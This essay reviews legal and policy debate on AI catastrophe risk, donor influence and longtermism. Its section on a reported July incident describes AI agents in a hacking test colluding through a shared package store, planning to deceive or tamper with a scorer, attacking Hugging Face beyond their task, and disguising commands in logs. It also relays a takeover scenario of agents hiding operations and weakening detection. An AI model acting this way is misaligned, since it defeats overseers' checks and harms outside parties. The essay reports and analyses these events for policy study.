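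A defender of the 2017 essay could point out that Calo spoke of modelling a mammal's intelligence "in full", and that a model that proves theorems still can't forage or raise young. But an AI system wouldn't need those skills to break into a power company's computers.

Newport (2026) argues in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* that nobody knows how to build a machine too capable for people to control, or whether one is possible. Newport thinks building one would take many more technical breakthroughs and that enlarging language models won't be nearly enough. AI companies expect their models to help design better ones, but Newport regards that as an idea from the 1960s that lets people discuss science fiction without engaging with the technical obstacles.

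The Riemann proof, which came two months later, doesn't refute this. Mathematics suits AI unusually well because a computer can check the answer, which it can't do for a plan to seize control of a government. But the proof does make it much harder to be confident that the missing breakthroughs are far away, since few people in 2017 would have expected it so soon.

There is also good evidence that language models' ability on written tests doesn't always help people in a laboratory. The models outperform experts on written tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised laboratory trial with 153 novices to test whether this lets beginners do practical work that terrorists could misuse. Help from mid-2025 models made no significant difference to whether the novices completed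 a core set of tasks.

The trial is far more informative than the few earlier hands-on studies, which had ten participants or fewer. The researchers also fixed their statistical plan before they knew who had received help. The result supports Calo's view that the route from malicious use to mass death is narrow. But the models were more than a year old by the end of 2026, and a trial of novices can't show what a trained biologist could do with the same help. A study of this size could also have missed a small benefit.

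### The break-in at Hugging Face

The July attack on Hugging Face bears more directly on Calo's paperclip argument. Two staff members from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and a colleague from the research group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what they learned.

OpenAI was testing its agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. Each agent had to use a known weakness in a piece of software to retrieve a hidden string of data, called a flag. Some of the exercises were unintentionally impossible, and agents stuck on them looked for ways to cheat. They discovered they could leave messages for one another in a shared store of software packages. About 1,200 agents, all supposed to be isolated, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week.

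Within hours the agents had worked out how to generate the flag for any exercise. They expected the scoring program to read the record of their work and disqualify cheaters, so instead of simply submitting the flag, they began large joint projects to deceive the scorer or tamper with it. Some agents risked failing their own exercise to get information for the others. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to find out how the scorer worked, and acknowledged in their written reasoning that this was outside their assigned task.

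As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never installed the check the agents were trying to evade, so the agents could have submitted the flags and passed. They attacked another company in pursuit of a trivial goal that they had also misunderstood. Calo thought this combination of a narrow aim and great ability was too strange to take seriously, but it has now occurred on a small scale. The agents were still very far from being able to overpower humanity.

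OpenAI lost control of its agents for days without realising it. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), the company didn't know during the attack on Hugging Face that its agents were responsible. In a summary of the investigation, Greenblatt (2026) adds that, by OpenAI's account, agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May.

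People who know the case well disagree about what it means. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, says in the AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test* that basic engineering would have prevented the incident. She thinks talk of rogue machines attributes intent to software that has none, and lets OpenAI avoid responsibility while making its products look powerful. Her point about engineering is persuasive, but it doesn't make the incident less worrying, because if one of the richest AI companies neglected simple precautions while testing its agents' hacking skills, others may too.

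Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, is much more pessimistic. Writing in a personal capacity in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026), she says that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the incident feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She expects that within another six months agents will probably be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company. They might then bring newer models into it and weaken the systems meant to detect them. If the company handed over more and more of its work, the agents could gain control of its future models, and eventually of the governments and armies that relied on those models.

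Nobody has observed any of those later steps. The 50% figure can't be a measurement either, because nobody knows how long the route is or whether it leads to a takeover. Readers of Cotra's post asked how a takeover would happen. One of them listed possible mechanisms, but most, such as a robot coup, seemed out of reach within six months. Greenblatt reports that the agents "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans". They were trying to fool a scoring program. Cotra agrees that they made little effort to hide from people, but thinks they could easily have hidden.

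The incident shows that large numbers of AI agents can cooperate, deceive an automated check and attack an outside company without their maker's knowledge. It doesn't show that agents can keep power once people try to stop them, let alone kill everyone. According to LawAI, Mackenzie Arnold said in August that the issues had "moved from theoretical to urgent in a matter of weeks". That is true of escapes from test environments, the subject of Arnold's demand for compulsory reporting, but extinction remains a conjecture.

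### Deciding without a probability

Regulators normally compare what a rule costs with the harm it should prevent. Suppose that a safety rule would cost $20 billion and would halve the chance of a disaster costing $50 trillion. These numbers are invented. The benefit to expect from the rule is:

expected benefit = chance of disaster × ½ × $50 trillion

| Chance of disaster without the rule | Expected benefit | Result |
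|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | $250 billion | Well worth the cost |
| 1 in 1,250 | $20 billion | Breaks even |
| 1 in 10,000 | $2.5 billion | Not worth the cost |

Legislators should vote for the rule if they accept the highest estimate and against it if they accept the lowest. Officials sometimes calculate how likely a disaster would have to be for a rule's benefits to equal its costs. The US Department of Homeland Security has used this break-even method for rules against terrorism. Legislators still have to judge whether the disaster is that likely.

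*AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor 2025) argues that nobody has a sound way to estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car crash from millions of past crashes, and a poker player can calculate odds from the number of cards in the pack. An AI catastrophe has no similar record and no precise model, so the published probabilities are personal judgements, which often differ by a factor of ten, a hundred or more. Nobody can reliably measure the benefits that society gives up when it restricts AI, either.

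The Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the danger may turn out to be zero once researchers know more. An asteroid called YR4 posed a risk of this kind. In early 2025 astronomers gave it about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements then showed that it would miss. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast misalignment with nuclear war, whose probability further observation is unlikely to settle. A speculative risk in this sense deserves investigation, since astronomers learned that YR4 would miss only because they kept observing it.

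American courts have let agencies act before the evidence is complete, within limits. In *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* (1976), a federal appeals court upheld restrictions on lead in petrol although scientists still disputed how harmful it was. Four years later, the Supreme Court threw out a strict limit on workplace exposure to benzene because the agency hadn't shown that there was a significant risk to reduce. The leading opinion said that a one-in-a-billion chance of dying from a drink of chlorinated water clearly wouldn't count as significant, while a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying from breathing petrol fumes might.

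Each decision depended on the wording of a particular statute, and Congress could write a different test for AI. But if Congress only told an agency to prevent significant risks, the agency would have to show a court that extinction was one of them. Lead and benzene had already injured people, so regulators had medical evidence. An AI regulator could cite the July break-in as evidence about escapes, but for extinction it would have only arguments and forecasts.

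A precautionary rule seems to avoid the problem of missing probabilities by shifting the burden of proof. In its strictest form, it bars a company from doing anything that might endanger the public until the company proves that the activity is safe. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, call this rule "simply bad policy", though critics might expect LawAI to favour it, because it ignores the possibility that regulation does more harm than the danger it prevents. They treat the European Union's milder version, which weighs the costs of acting against the costs of failing to act, as possibly compatible with their own approach. But weighing those costs still requires the missing probabilities.

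Some scholars go further and treat extinction as an infinite loss, so that even the smallest chance of it outweighs any finite benefit. Winter and Bullock accept the logic but deny that it settles what governments should do. They argue that AI might prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic, so restricting it could also risk an infinite loss. They add that restricting research in democracies might do little good if it continued in authoritarian states. Narayanan and Kapoor say that sums involving infinities tend to produce absurd conclusions. Winter, who directs LawAI, agrees with the institute's opponents on this point, so an objection to infinite stakes doesn't apply to its current position.

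Cass Sunstein's *Averting Catastrophe* (2021) offers a more careful way to prepare for the worst case. Sunstein uses the economist Frank Knight's distinction between risk, where people know the odds, and uncertainty, where they don't. Someone drawing a ball from an urn faces risk if they know it holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones, and uncertainty if nobody knows what is in it.

Arbel, Tokson and Lin rely on maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Sunstein's usual objection is that governments that follow it give up large and likely gains to avoid remote harms. The rule is most attractive when the probability of a catastrophe is unknown, but even then Sunstein urges caution about applying it if avoiding the catastrophe would be extremely costly. A new technology may also bring what Sunstein calls miracles, enormous benefits whose probability is equally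 unknown.

Applied to AI, this supports precautions with small downsides much better than those with large ones. A duty to report serious incidents imposes little burden and gives up no major breakthrough, so a government can adopt it without deciding which forecast is right. A long ban on training more capable models might delay a cure for cancer or a defence against a new virus. If both the ban and its absence could end in catastrophe, maximin gives no clear answer. The licences that Arbel, Tokson and Lin propose fall between these two measures, and the maximin case for them weakens the more often a regulator refuses a licence.

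Winter and Bullock try to limit the harm to innovation by spending public money instead. They would have governments devote "an almost unlimited amount of money, effort, and political capital" to expertise, information and legal powers. They reason that a measure with a 95% chance of being useless would still repay its cost a thousand times over if it had a 5% chance of helping with a change as large as the Industrial Revolution. This expected-value argument relies on an invented probability, and the same reasoning could justify nearly unlimited spending on any sufficiently frightening possibility. It also assumes that such a change might come within ten years, which they say is beyond the scope of their essay to defend. Their practical case is stronger, since hiring engineers and inspectors restricts nobody and would be useful even if AI progressed slowly.

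### What a court would need

A legislature can act on a reasonable suspicion, but a court has to decide a dispute between particular people on the evidence they bring. Someone who sued an AI company for endangering humanity would probably not reach trial.

American federal courts hear only plaintiffs who have standing, which requires an injury that has happened or is about to happen. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court turned away lawyers, journalists and campaigners who feared that the government was intercepting their calls, because a threatened injury must be "certainly impending". In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit agency had wrongly marked thousands of people as possible terrorists. The Court refused damages to those whose reports had not gone to any outside business, even though there had been a risk that they would. A member of the public who fears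 extinction has a weaker claim to standing than those people had. Hugging Face could sue, because the agents did break into its systems. State courts have their own standing rules, some of which are more generous.

A plaintiff with a real injury still has to show who caused it. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026), Hugging Face reported the attack to the FBI without knowing who or what was behind it. In this case, investigators traced the attack to one company. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that people can usually trace a car crash to a faulty product, but still disagree, after years of research, about what harm social media feeds have caused. The gradual harm from chatbots that Kolt fears would probably be just as hard to prove.

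The records may be unreliable. The METR investigators had about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, far more than most plaintiffs could hope to obtain. The transcripts were so long that the investigators had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could also redact what the investigators published. In about 7% of the transcripts, an agent ran one command while making it look as if it had run another. These were small and rather obvious tests, but a court in a later case might have to rely on logs that agents had falsified more skilfully.

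A negligence claim would depend on which account of the incident a jury accepted. If Khlaaf is right that ordinary engineering would have prevented the break-in, a victim could name the missing precaution and win under existing law. Winning would be harder if the break-in was a "normal accident", which usually means one to be expected from a system's complexity, even when nobody makes an obvious mistake. Weil's proposal for strict liability would matter much more in that case.

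Weil's punitive damages would require a jury to put a price on a disaster that never happened. Juries already estimate some uncertain outcomes, such as what a dead child would have earned, but they can base those estimates on statistics about millions of real careers. Federal judges must exclude expert evidence that lacks a reliable method, so a jury might never hear an economist's estimate of the probability of extinction.

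The Constitution adds two obstacles. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be lawful. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), it held that a jury may not punish a company for injuring people who are not part of the lawsuit. If the firm with the damaged computers in the earlier example had lost $1 million, a punitive award of $10 billion would be 10,000 times its loss, and nearly all of it would be for the danger to everyone else. A legislature might avoid some of these problems by charging developers in advance, through a fee or compulsory insurance, but setting the fee or premium would still require an estimate of the risk.

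### Resilience instead of forecasts

Narayanan and Kapoor would make law depend less on such estimates. They expect AI to change the world about as much as electricity or the internet did, and in a similar way, with people slowly building products and reorganising their work around it. In a later essay, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they stress that "normal" doesn't mean mundane or predictable. Because lawmakers can't know whose forecast is right, Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that would help, or at least do no harm, even if the forecast behind them proved wrong.

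They call their strategy resilience, which means improving society's ability to absorb a shock and carry on. Fraudsters can use a language model to write convincing emails, for example, but the model can't distinguish a fraudulent email from honest marketing. Better email filters and safer browsers stop the fraud whether a person or a machine wrote the message. Similarly, suppliers that screen orders for synthetic DNA make it harder to build a biological weapon, wherever the instructions came from. Their other measures include reporting rules, protection for whistleblowers and independent researchers, early-warning systems, and more technical experts in government.

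They oppose what they call nonproliferation, meaning rules that try to keep powerful AI in a few hands, such as licences to build models or bans on publishing them. The necessary knowledge is already widespread and the cost of training falls every year, so a government would have to make such rules ever harsher to keep them working. If the rules left thousands of businesses dependent on the same few models, one flaw could expose all of them.

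These critics also argue from political philosophy that the state in a liberal democracy shouldn't limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They report that many of the scholars who opposed California's SB 1047 did so for this reason, not to protect the industry. The principle is attractive but hard to apply, since reasonable people have rejected the case for many laws, including some against pollution. It is a better reason to require stronger justification for a law than to rule the law out.

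Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention?*, turn the objection about speculative premises into something closer to a legal test. They are replying to Derek Thompson, who accepts that AI's economic effects will be slow but considers its dangers abnormal, partly because models develop abilities that surprise their makers. They say that a measure needs more justification if it acts on harm that hasn't yet happened, if it burdens people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, or if officials impose it by decree instead of through normal lawmaking. They support this with the example of encryption. In the 1990s the US government restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Courts and later governments undid the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

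The test is useful because it doesn't require estimating a probability. A law requiring companies to report incidents passes easily. Requiring a licence for every new model needs a much stronger argument, and an emergency order blocking a model's release needs the strongest. But the concern about burdening innocent companies assumes that a malicious user does the harm. Nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face, and the company that built and ran them was directly responsible, so one of the main objections to restricting developers has little force in cases of misalignment.

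The July incident also weakened a reassuring claim in the 2025 essay. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a robot sent to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible. If it broke traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, they say, its makers would immediately shut it down and redesign it, long before anyone trusted it with important decisions. As this account would predict, OpenAI's agents misbehaved in a test rather than in a hospital or a bank. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the main model was a prototype never intended for release. But the agents did real damage during the test, and the company didn't shut them down immediately because it hadn't noticed.

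*AI is not normal technology*, a reply on LessWrong, disputes an earlier step in the argument. Narayanan and Kapoor reason that AI is normal because its effects will arrive gradually, as those of past technologies did. The reply calls this a non sequitur, because effects might arrive gradually at first and still become unlike anything before them. The objection is logically correct, but it doesn't show that AI's effects will become unlike anything before them. The reply adds that many of Narayanan and Kapoor's policies may be right anyway.

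Among lawyers, Paul Ohm has received the idea most warmly. In *The New "Normal"*, Ohm (2026) thinks its most important achievement is to put the burden of proof on people who say that AI will be unlike every earlier technology. Ohm also concludes that legislators who write safety laws now, before anyone knows what superintelligent systems would look like, would aim at the wrong targets. The burden of proof matters a great deal when the evidence is this thin, because whoever bears it usually loses. But the same burden need not apply to every law. Demanding strong proof makes sense before banning a technology, but much less sense before requiring a company to report that its agents have broken into someone else's computers.

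Ohm's main complaint about resilience is that it should focus more on how AI adds to the power of a few very rich companies and their political allies, and less on mild measures such as research funding and early-warning systems. On this view, if a handful of investors will profit from reckless development, the law should deal with that now. A scholar can therefore reject the extinction forecast and still want stronger rules than Narayanan and Kapoor do.

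Kapoor and Narayanan concede that governments have done little to build resilience. Building it requires money from Congress and cooperation between many agencies, while a president can restrict a few AI companies with little help. Resilience also depends on a society surviving the shock, so it is a poor answer to the risk of extinction. Kapoor and Narayanan also acknowledge that some of the measures they favour, such as publishing powerful models so that more people can study and defend against them, would make a superintelligent system harder to control. They recommend those measures cautiously and want governments to be ready to change course.

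Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, says what might make that necessary. The framework holds "unless and until" the pattern breaks, for instance through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, says it would be wrong to dismiss people who expect this within a few years, since many are well informed and some have impressive forecasting records. This is a good reason to plan for the possibility, though not proof that they are right.

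So Winter and Bullock disagree with Narayanan and Kapoor partly about timing. Setting up a competent regulator takes years, and Winter and Bullock fear that a government that waits for unmistakable evidence will start too late. They would give officials flexible powers in advance. Narayanan and Kapoor might distrust those powers if they included control over which models companies may release. Recursive self-improvement would probably begin inside a company, out of public view, so a government could change course in time only if someone at the company noticed it and had to report it.

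## Whether donors and ideology shape the research, and to whom it answers

Winter and Bullock want governments to hold flexible powers over AI companies in reserve. Those powers would be of little use unless officials dared to use them against some of the richest people in the world. In *Oligarchy, State, and Cryptopia* (2025), Julie Cohen doubts that the usual tools of regulation still work on such people, and argues that longtermism helps explain why some of them regard regulation as persecution. Donors with longtermist views paid for much of the early legal research on AI catastrophe, so it is fair to ask whether that research serves the people Cohen describes.

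### The power of a few founders

Cohen, who teaches law at Georgetown, takes the idea of an oligarch from the political scientist Jeffrey Winters. An oligarch controls enormous wealth and uses it politically to protect that wealth and the position that comes with it. Under the rule of law, oligarchs usually leave the use of force to the state in return for protection of their property, and put most of their effort into avoiding tax. Cohen thinks the men who run the largest technology companies are losing interest in this bargain.

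Their power over their own companies is unusually personal. Many keep control through two classes of shares with different numbers of votes. Suppose a founder owns 12 of a company's 100 shares, with ten votes each, and every other share has one vote. The founder has 120 votes and everybody else together has 88, so an owner of 12% of the company can outvote all the others. Shareholders can't remove such a founder, and American law seldom makes executives pay personally for what their companies do wrong. Google and Facebook have two-class structures, though Cohen acknowledges that Apple, Amazon and OpenAI have different ones.

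Government agencies, schools and media companies also depend on the companies' software and file storage, and billions of people depend on their platforms. The tycoons of the nineteenth century had great economic power too, but they lacked the constantly updated records that these companies have of what their customers do. Cohen argues that this combination lets technology executives defy regulators much more openly than other executives do. They have disobeyed enforcement orders and stirred up their users against proposed laws, and some have begun to rearrange the government through Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency.

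Cohen also discusses these men's beliefs, saying that "at least some" of them see themselves as effective altruist humanitarians. By Cohen's account, effective altruism treats small gifts to the homeless or the hungry as largely wasted and a great fortune as the first step towards doing great good, which makes extreme inequality look like a virtue. Cohen describes longtermism as the most extreme version, one that lends moral certainty to untested schemes for remaking society. To someone who believes in such a scheme, antitrust law, data protection and precautionary rules for AI look like threats to a wonderful future.

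### What general AI and space settlement do for them

Cohen's article is about the effects that attempts to build artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across intellectual work) or a city on Mars have while they are under way. It doesn't try to predict whether anyone will succeed.

Musk wants settlements on Mars, and Jeff Bezos wants enormous space stations. Both say these would house future people once the Earth no longer can. Meanwhile, their companies compete for government contracts to build rockets, lunar landers and satellites. As private firms take over this work, public agencies lose the ability to do it and have to supervise the firms using whatever data the firms provide. A single accident could also fill the space near the Earth with debris and disable the satellites that everyone else relies on. Cohen doesn't expect much democracy in the colonies, because some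 critical operations on a space station need a strict chain of command.

The promise of general AI gives people a reason to put off acting on present problems. If a future machine will solve climate change, famine and disease, regulating carbon emissions now can seem pointless. The pursuit of that machine draws scientists from universities into companies that can stop them publishing. It also replaces employees, teachers, regulators and judges with software, and Cohen thinks much of the purpose is to remove people who might object.

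The claim about motive is hard to prove, and Cohen calls the whole account "speculative". The claims about effects, such as universities losing their computer scientists, are stronger because they do not depend on whether general AI ever arrives or on what its builders believe about the far future.

### How far the argument reaches the funded lawyers

Cohen doesn't name LawAI, CLAIR or the UCLA programme when discussing longtermism and general AI. The closest Cohen comes is an aside on "doomerism", the school that thinks the chance of AI killing everyone should count for more. Cohen says entrepreneurs of this school want to speed up safety research alongside AI development. That describes some company founders reasonably well, but it doesn't fit Arbel, Tokson and Lin, who would let regulators prohibit some kinds of AI, or Weil, who would make developers pay for disasters that haven't happened.

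The main argument fits the funded scholars even less well. Cohen describes longtermists as resenting precautionary regulation of AI, but several of these scholars have spent years proposing it. Cohen also gives the investor Marc Andreessen a central role in developing longtermist ideology. But Andreessen's 2023 manifesto lists "existential risk" among the ideas he blames for demoralising society, and his firm fought the safety bills in California and New York. Cohen therefore groups bitter opponents together as longtermists. The description of effective altruism is also one-sided, since the movement began largely with a focus on global poverty and still gives a great deal to health charities that help people alive today.

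Cohen's account of power holds up despite these mistakes, and it raises a problem for anyone who wants a strong AI regulator. If a few founders can reshape government agencies, they may one day choose who runs the licensing office, which could then use its power over dangerous models to block their rivals' models. Winter and Bullock's plan seems most open to this worry, because flexible powers are useful to whoever holds them. However, Cohen offers no alternative and concludes that remedies will have to come from new ideas or from the history of other times and places.

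Two law professors who reviewed the article for Jotwell, an online journal in which scholars recommend work they like, go a little further than Cohen. Jodi Short, reviewing a draft from March 2025, says that "many prominent tech oligarchs" adhere to effective altruism, while the published article says "at least some". Neither gives a count. Ignacio Cofone, in a review from January 2026, adds that longtermism morally endorses "consolidating control today" for the sake of long-term welfare. Cohen comes close to this in saying that longtermism excuses inequality and favours grand schemes.

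Neither reviewer mentions the funded legal research, but one of Cofone's points applies to it. Cofone says that technical checks such as model evaluations can't replace confronting private control of essential infrastructure, and that debates about "AI safety" alone miss where power lies. Much of LawAI's work concerns evaluations, incident reports and similar measures, and a company could comply with all of them while its founder kept all the voting power. The obvious reply is that a rule against helping terrorists make a virus can work without changing who owns the company. The omission is also not unique to longtermists. Paul Ohm made a similar complaint about Narayanan and Kapoor, who reject the extinction forecast altogether.

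The donors don't fit Cohen's theory well. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, is the main donor behind Coefficient Giving, and Jaan Tallinn made money from Skype. Both owe their fortunes to technology, but neither controls a dominant platform. They have a more ordinary conflict of interest, because both invested in Anthropic in 2021. FTX, whose charitable arm supported the Legal Priorities Project, invested in Anthropic the following year. An investor in one AI company could gain from rules that its rivals find harder to meet. This conflict is a better reason for suspicion than a belief about the far future, though it doesn't show that anyone asked a lawyer to write such rules.

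### A researcher inside the Legal Priorities Project

*Existential Advocacy* (2024), the first empirical study of the funded lawyers, provides the best evidence of how they think. For this ethnography, John Bliss, a law professor at the University of Denver, sat in on 59 online meetings of the Legal Priorities Project over five months in 2021 and 2022 and read its internal documents. Over three years, Bliss also interviewed 53 people from more than two dozen organisations and attended over twenty conferences and workshops.

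Ideology shaped what these lawyers worked on, as they acknowledged. The project's staff began by asking which of all the world's problems they should work on, whereas most lawyers who want to change society start with a cause they already care about or a community that asks for help. The staff judged problems by three tests from effective altruism: how much harm a problem could do, how far other people were neglecting it, and whether lawyers could do anything about it. At first they favoured engineered pandemics, because a lawsuit against an unsafe laboratory seemed feasible. They thought AI was just as important but less open to legal action, and moved towards it when new opportunities arose.

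One internal plan began with a world in which "humanity's long-term potential is safeguarded". The staff admitted that this goal was far too vague to guide decisions, so they worked backwards to what would have to happen first. Policymakers would need to know and value research on existential risk. Before that, the project would have to get to know policymakers and encourage its affiliates to take policy jobs. The later careers of LawAI's former scholars at the European AI Office fit this plan well. Many public-interest groups have similar ambitions, but officials who read the project's research should know that gaining influence was part of its purpose.

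One person Bliss interviewed said that policymakers dislike the language of effective altruism, so "you need to speak a different dialect with them". Others said they played down uncertainty when trying to persuade people. This may partly explain why LawAI has described itself in more restrained terms since 2024.

### Speaking for people who can't reply

Lawyers who campaign for a cause have long faced the complaint that they decide for the people they claim to help. In 1976 Derrick Bell, later a leading figure in critical race theory, argued that civil rights lawyers had put racially integrated schools first when many Black families cared more about the quality of teaching. The people whom the Legal Priorities Project hoped to protect can't state their priorities, as those families could, because they don't exist yet and, if the project is right about the danger, may never exist.

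Some of the advocates thought of future people as an unrepresented group, like the groups civil rights lawyers defend. Others rejected the word "represent", because a representative has duties to a client, and nobody can take instructions from someone unborn. Human values have also changed greatly over the centuries, so people in the distant future may want things nobody now would guess.

The advocates had two answers to this. One was to protect only what almost anyone would want, such as survival and a basic level of well-being. The other was to avoid irreversible decisions, so that later generations can choose for themselves. Preventing extinction satisfies both, since extinction would leave no one to have well-being or make choices. The answers help much less with ordinary policy. A lawyer can't use them to work out how much economic growth to give up for a small reduction in risk, and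 people in the future might have strong views about that.

Bliss tried out several names for this sort of accountability at one of the project's meetings. One was "astronomical value accountability", after an estimate that some 10^16 people could live in the future, more than a million for every person now alive. The staff didn't like it, partly because it sounded like strong longtermism, which most of them were unsure or sceptical about. One staff member proposed "internal accountability" instead, meaning that advocates who can't hear from the people they serve have to rely on the honesty of their own reasoning.

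This is candid, but it amounts to saying that the lawyers answer to themselves. Some saw the danger and checked their spending against the needs of living people. They would remind one another that the $5,000 for an event about future generations could instead have saved a child from a preventable disease. The comparison may well have made them spend more carefully, but it gave no living person the power to overrule them.

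Most of the advocates thought they should also answer to people alive today, who would suffer in any catastrophe. A few disagreed, and one said that following the values of "present humans" might be "almost irresponsible", because people are biased against thinking about unlikely dangers and distant generations. This view treats disagreement as a sign of bias, but a voter who thinks extinction too unlikely to worry about may have judged the odds correctly. Bliss makes this point too, asking whether such "biases" might be "pointing toward something true". If advocates dismiss every objection as bias, living people can no longer correct them.

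### Who was missing, and why few wanted a mass movement

The advocates worried about who was absent from their discussions, and said that the movement had too many white men and too few people from poorer countries. Bliss cites surveys of effective altruists in which 71% of respondents were male and 87% white in 2019, and 70.5% male and 76% white a year later. However, the Legal Priorities Project was more international than most groups in the field. The dozen or so people at its general meetings included members from Africa, Australia and Central and South America. Some diplomats from poorer countries distrusted proposals on existential risk, which they saw as coming from rich countries and drawing attention away from problems their own people already had.

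A project member from Kenya ran an eleven-week fellowship for about sixty law students in Nairobi. He reported that some of them at first found longtermism "almost ridiculous", given the poverty, hunger and corruption around them. By the end, according to his own survey, the fellows rated people in the far future as the group deserving the most concern. Bliss presents this as a hopeful sign that leadership could move to the global South. It is weaker evidence than it looks, because the man who surveyed the fellows had also taught them. The course also persuaded new people to accept the movement's existing priorities rather than letting them help set those priorities.

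Experience elsewhere suggests that legal campaigns do better with public support. Campaigners for same-sex marriage, for example, worked on public opinion and state laws as well as court cases, which may have made it easier for the Supreme Court to rule in their favour in 2015. The advocates Bliss describes knew this history but feared that "going broad" would turn existential risk into a partisan issue and weaken their method. Mass movements usually rely on anger, certainty and a clear enemy, whereas these advocates prized doubt and calm deliberation. Many wouldn't call themselves effective altruists or longtermists, for fear that loyalty to a group would cloud their judgement.

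Their caution may have helped them to reason well, but it also meant that a small group sought rules for everybody without first asking many people whether they wanted them. Bliss recommends that the movement grow and become more diverse. The later polls on AI weaken one reason for keeping it small, because a majority of American adults now say that AI is developing too fast. That gives campaigners a large audience, though wanting AI to slow down does not mean endorsing any particular licence or liability rule.

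### How much weight the study can bear

Bliss judged that the movement's public critics had "a very shallow and deeply inaccurate view" of it and generally knew nothing about its lawyers. Critics had accused people who worry about existential risk of indulging billionaires' fantasies and ignoring present suffering. The lawyers Bliss met talked a lot about present suffering, and several had come from campaigns for social justice or animals.

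Bliss's verdict concerns how much the critics knew and leaves open "the ultimate merit" of what they said. Some of their criticism doesn't depend on knowing the lawyers. One of the critics cited, the philosopher Kieran Setiya, was reviewing a book that defends longtermism, and he could be right or wrong about the book without any contact with the Legal Priorities Project. The verdict also doesn't cover Cohen, whose article appeared the following year, though Cohen's portrait of longtermism has the fault Bliss complained of.

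Readers have good reasons to be careful with the study. The Legal Priorities Project chose to let Bliss in, and its staff commented on the findings before publication. Bliss gradually moved from observer to participant, agrees that existential risk matters, and admits that friendly relations probably influenced some of the interpretations. A professorship at the University of Denver paid for the research, but Bliss later spent a year in residence at the project. Most of the quotations are anonymous and the internal documents are private, so other scholars can't check them.

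The choice of interviewees matters as much, because Bliss spoke to advocates who had found a place in the movement. People who had failed to get grants, or had left in frustration, might have described its openness to dissent differently. The formal observation also ended in 2022, before the organization changed its name and its revenue grew substantially. A dozen people who discuss first principles on a video call may behave differently once they are part of a much larger institute with a policy team.

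### What would show that money bends conclusions

Donors can shape a field without changing any scholar's views. A donor who funds only people who already fear an AI disaster will get a lot of research on AI disasters, all of it sincere. Donors have influenced the funded research in this way, since they and the Legal Priorities Project deliberately chose its subjects. The charge that scholars reach different conclusions because of who pays them is more serious.

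Disclosure helps readers see where to look for such an effect. Bliss's opening note names the source of the money and thanks the project for access, and the article describes the author's growing involvement, so a reader can discount the friendlier passages. LawAI, by contrast, doesn't name most of its donors or say which of its affiliates it pays. Disclosures would be more useful if they also covered whether a donor had suggested the topic or seen a draft. These details wouldn't prove or disprove influence, but outsiders can hardly begin to check for it without them.

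People with ties to the same institute disagree about how to regulate AI, which is some evidence against donor control. Winter and Bullock call the strictest version of the precautionary principle bad policy, while Arbel would consider banning some kinds of AI. Weil would rely mainly on the courts. The two people behind LawAI's automatability trigger disagree about whether AI needs much regulation.

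But nearly all of them agree that large-scale harm from AI deserves special attention from lawyers, which is the premise the donors care about most. A donor could let them argue about everything else. It would be much stronger evidence of independence if LawAI kept paying someone who had concluded that the whole subject was a waste of lawyers' time. One of Bliss's interviewees said that anyone who proved AI safety wasn't a big risk "would be celebrated". Some organisations in the movement do offer prizes for the best criticism of its views, but a prize for one essay is a much smaller commitment than funding a critic's career.

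Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who study existential risk but are not legal scholars, published a critique of their own field in 2021. Bliss cites it among the charges that the movement discourages some kinds of dissent. When it appeared, Cremer wrote that senior scholars had told them in private that people who criticised leading effective altruists could lose their funding. This shows that some scholars were afraid, but not that a donor would have punished them. Fear alone could still keep a young lawyer on a one-year fellowship from writing a critical article, and such self-censorship would leave no public record.

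### A precedent in economics lessons for judges

Donors' influence on legal thought is easier to study in an older case. From 1976, the law professor Henry Manne ran short, intensive economics courses for American federal judges, with money from businesses and conservative foundations. By 1999, almost half of all federal judges had attended. The teachers were serious economists, including the liberal Paul Samuelson and the free-market Milton Friedman.

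In *Ideas Have Consequences*, the economists Elliott Ash, Daniel Chen and Suresh Naidu measured the effect by comparing each judge's decisions before and after the course. Simply comparing judges who went with judges who didn't would prove little, because judges who already liked free markets might have been keener to go. More judges applied than there were places, and they were admitted in the order they applied, so the organisers are less likely to have picked judges who were about to change their views anyway.

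After the course, judges used more economic language in their opinions and decided economic cases more conservatively. They ruled against regulatory agencies more often and gave harsher criminal sentences. Federal judges are appointed for life, so they had no need to please Manne's donors. They seem to have absorbed what they heard, and many of the donors would have liked the resulting decisions, though they hadn't asked for any.

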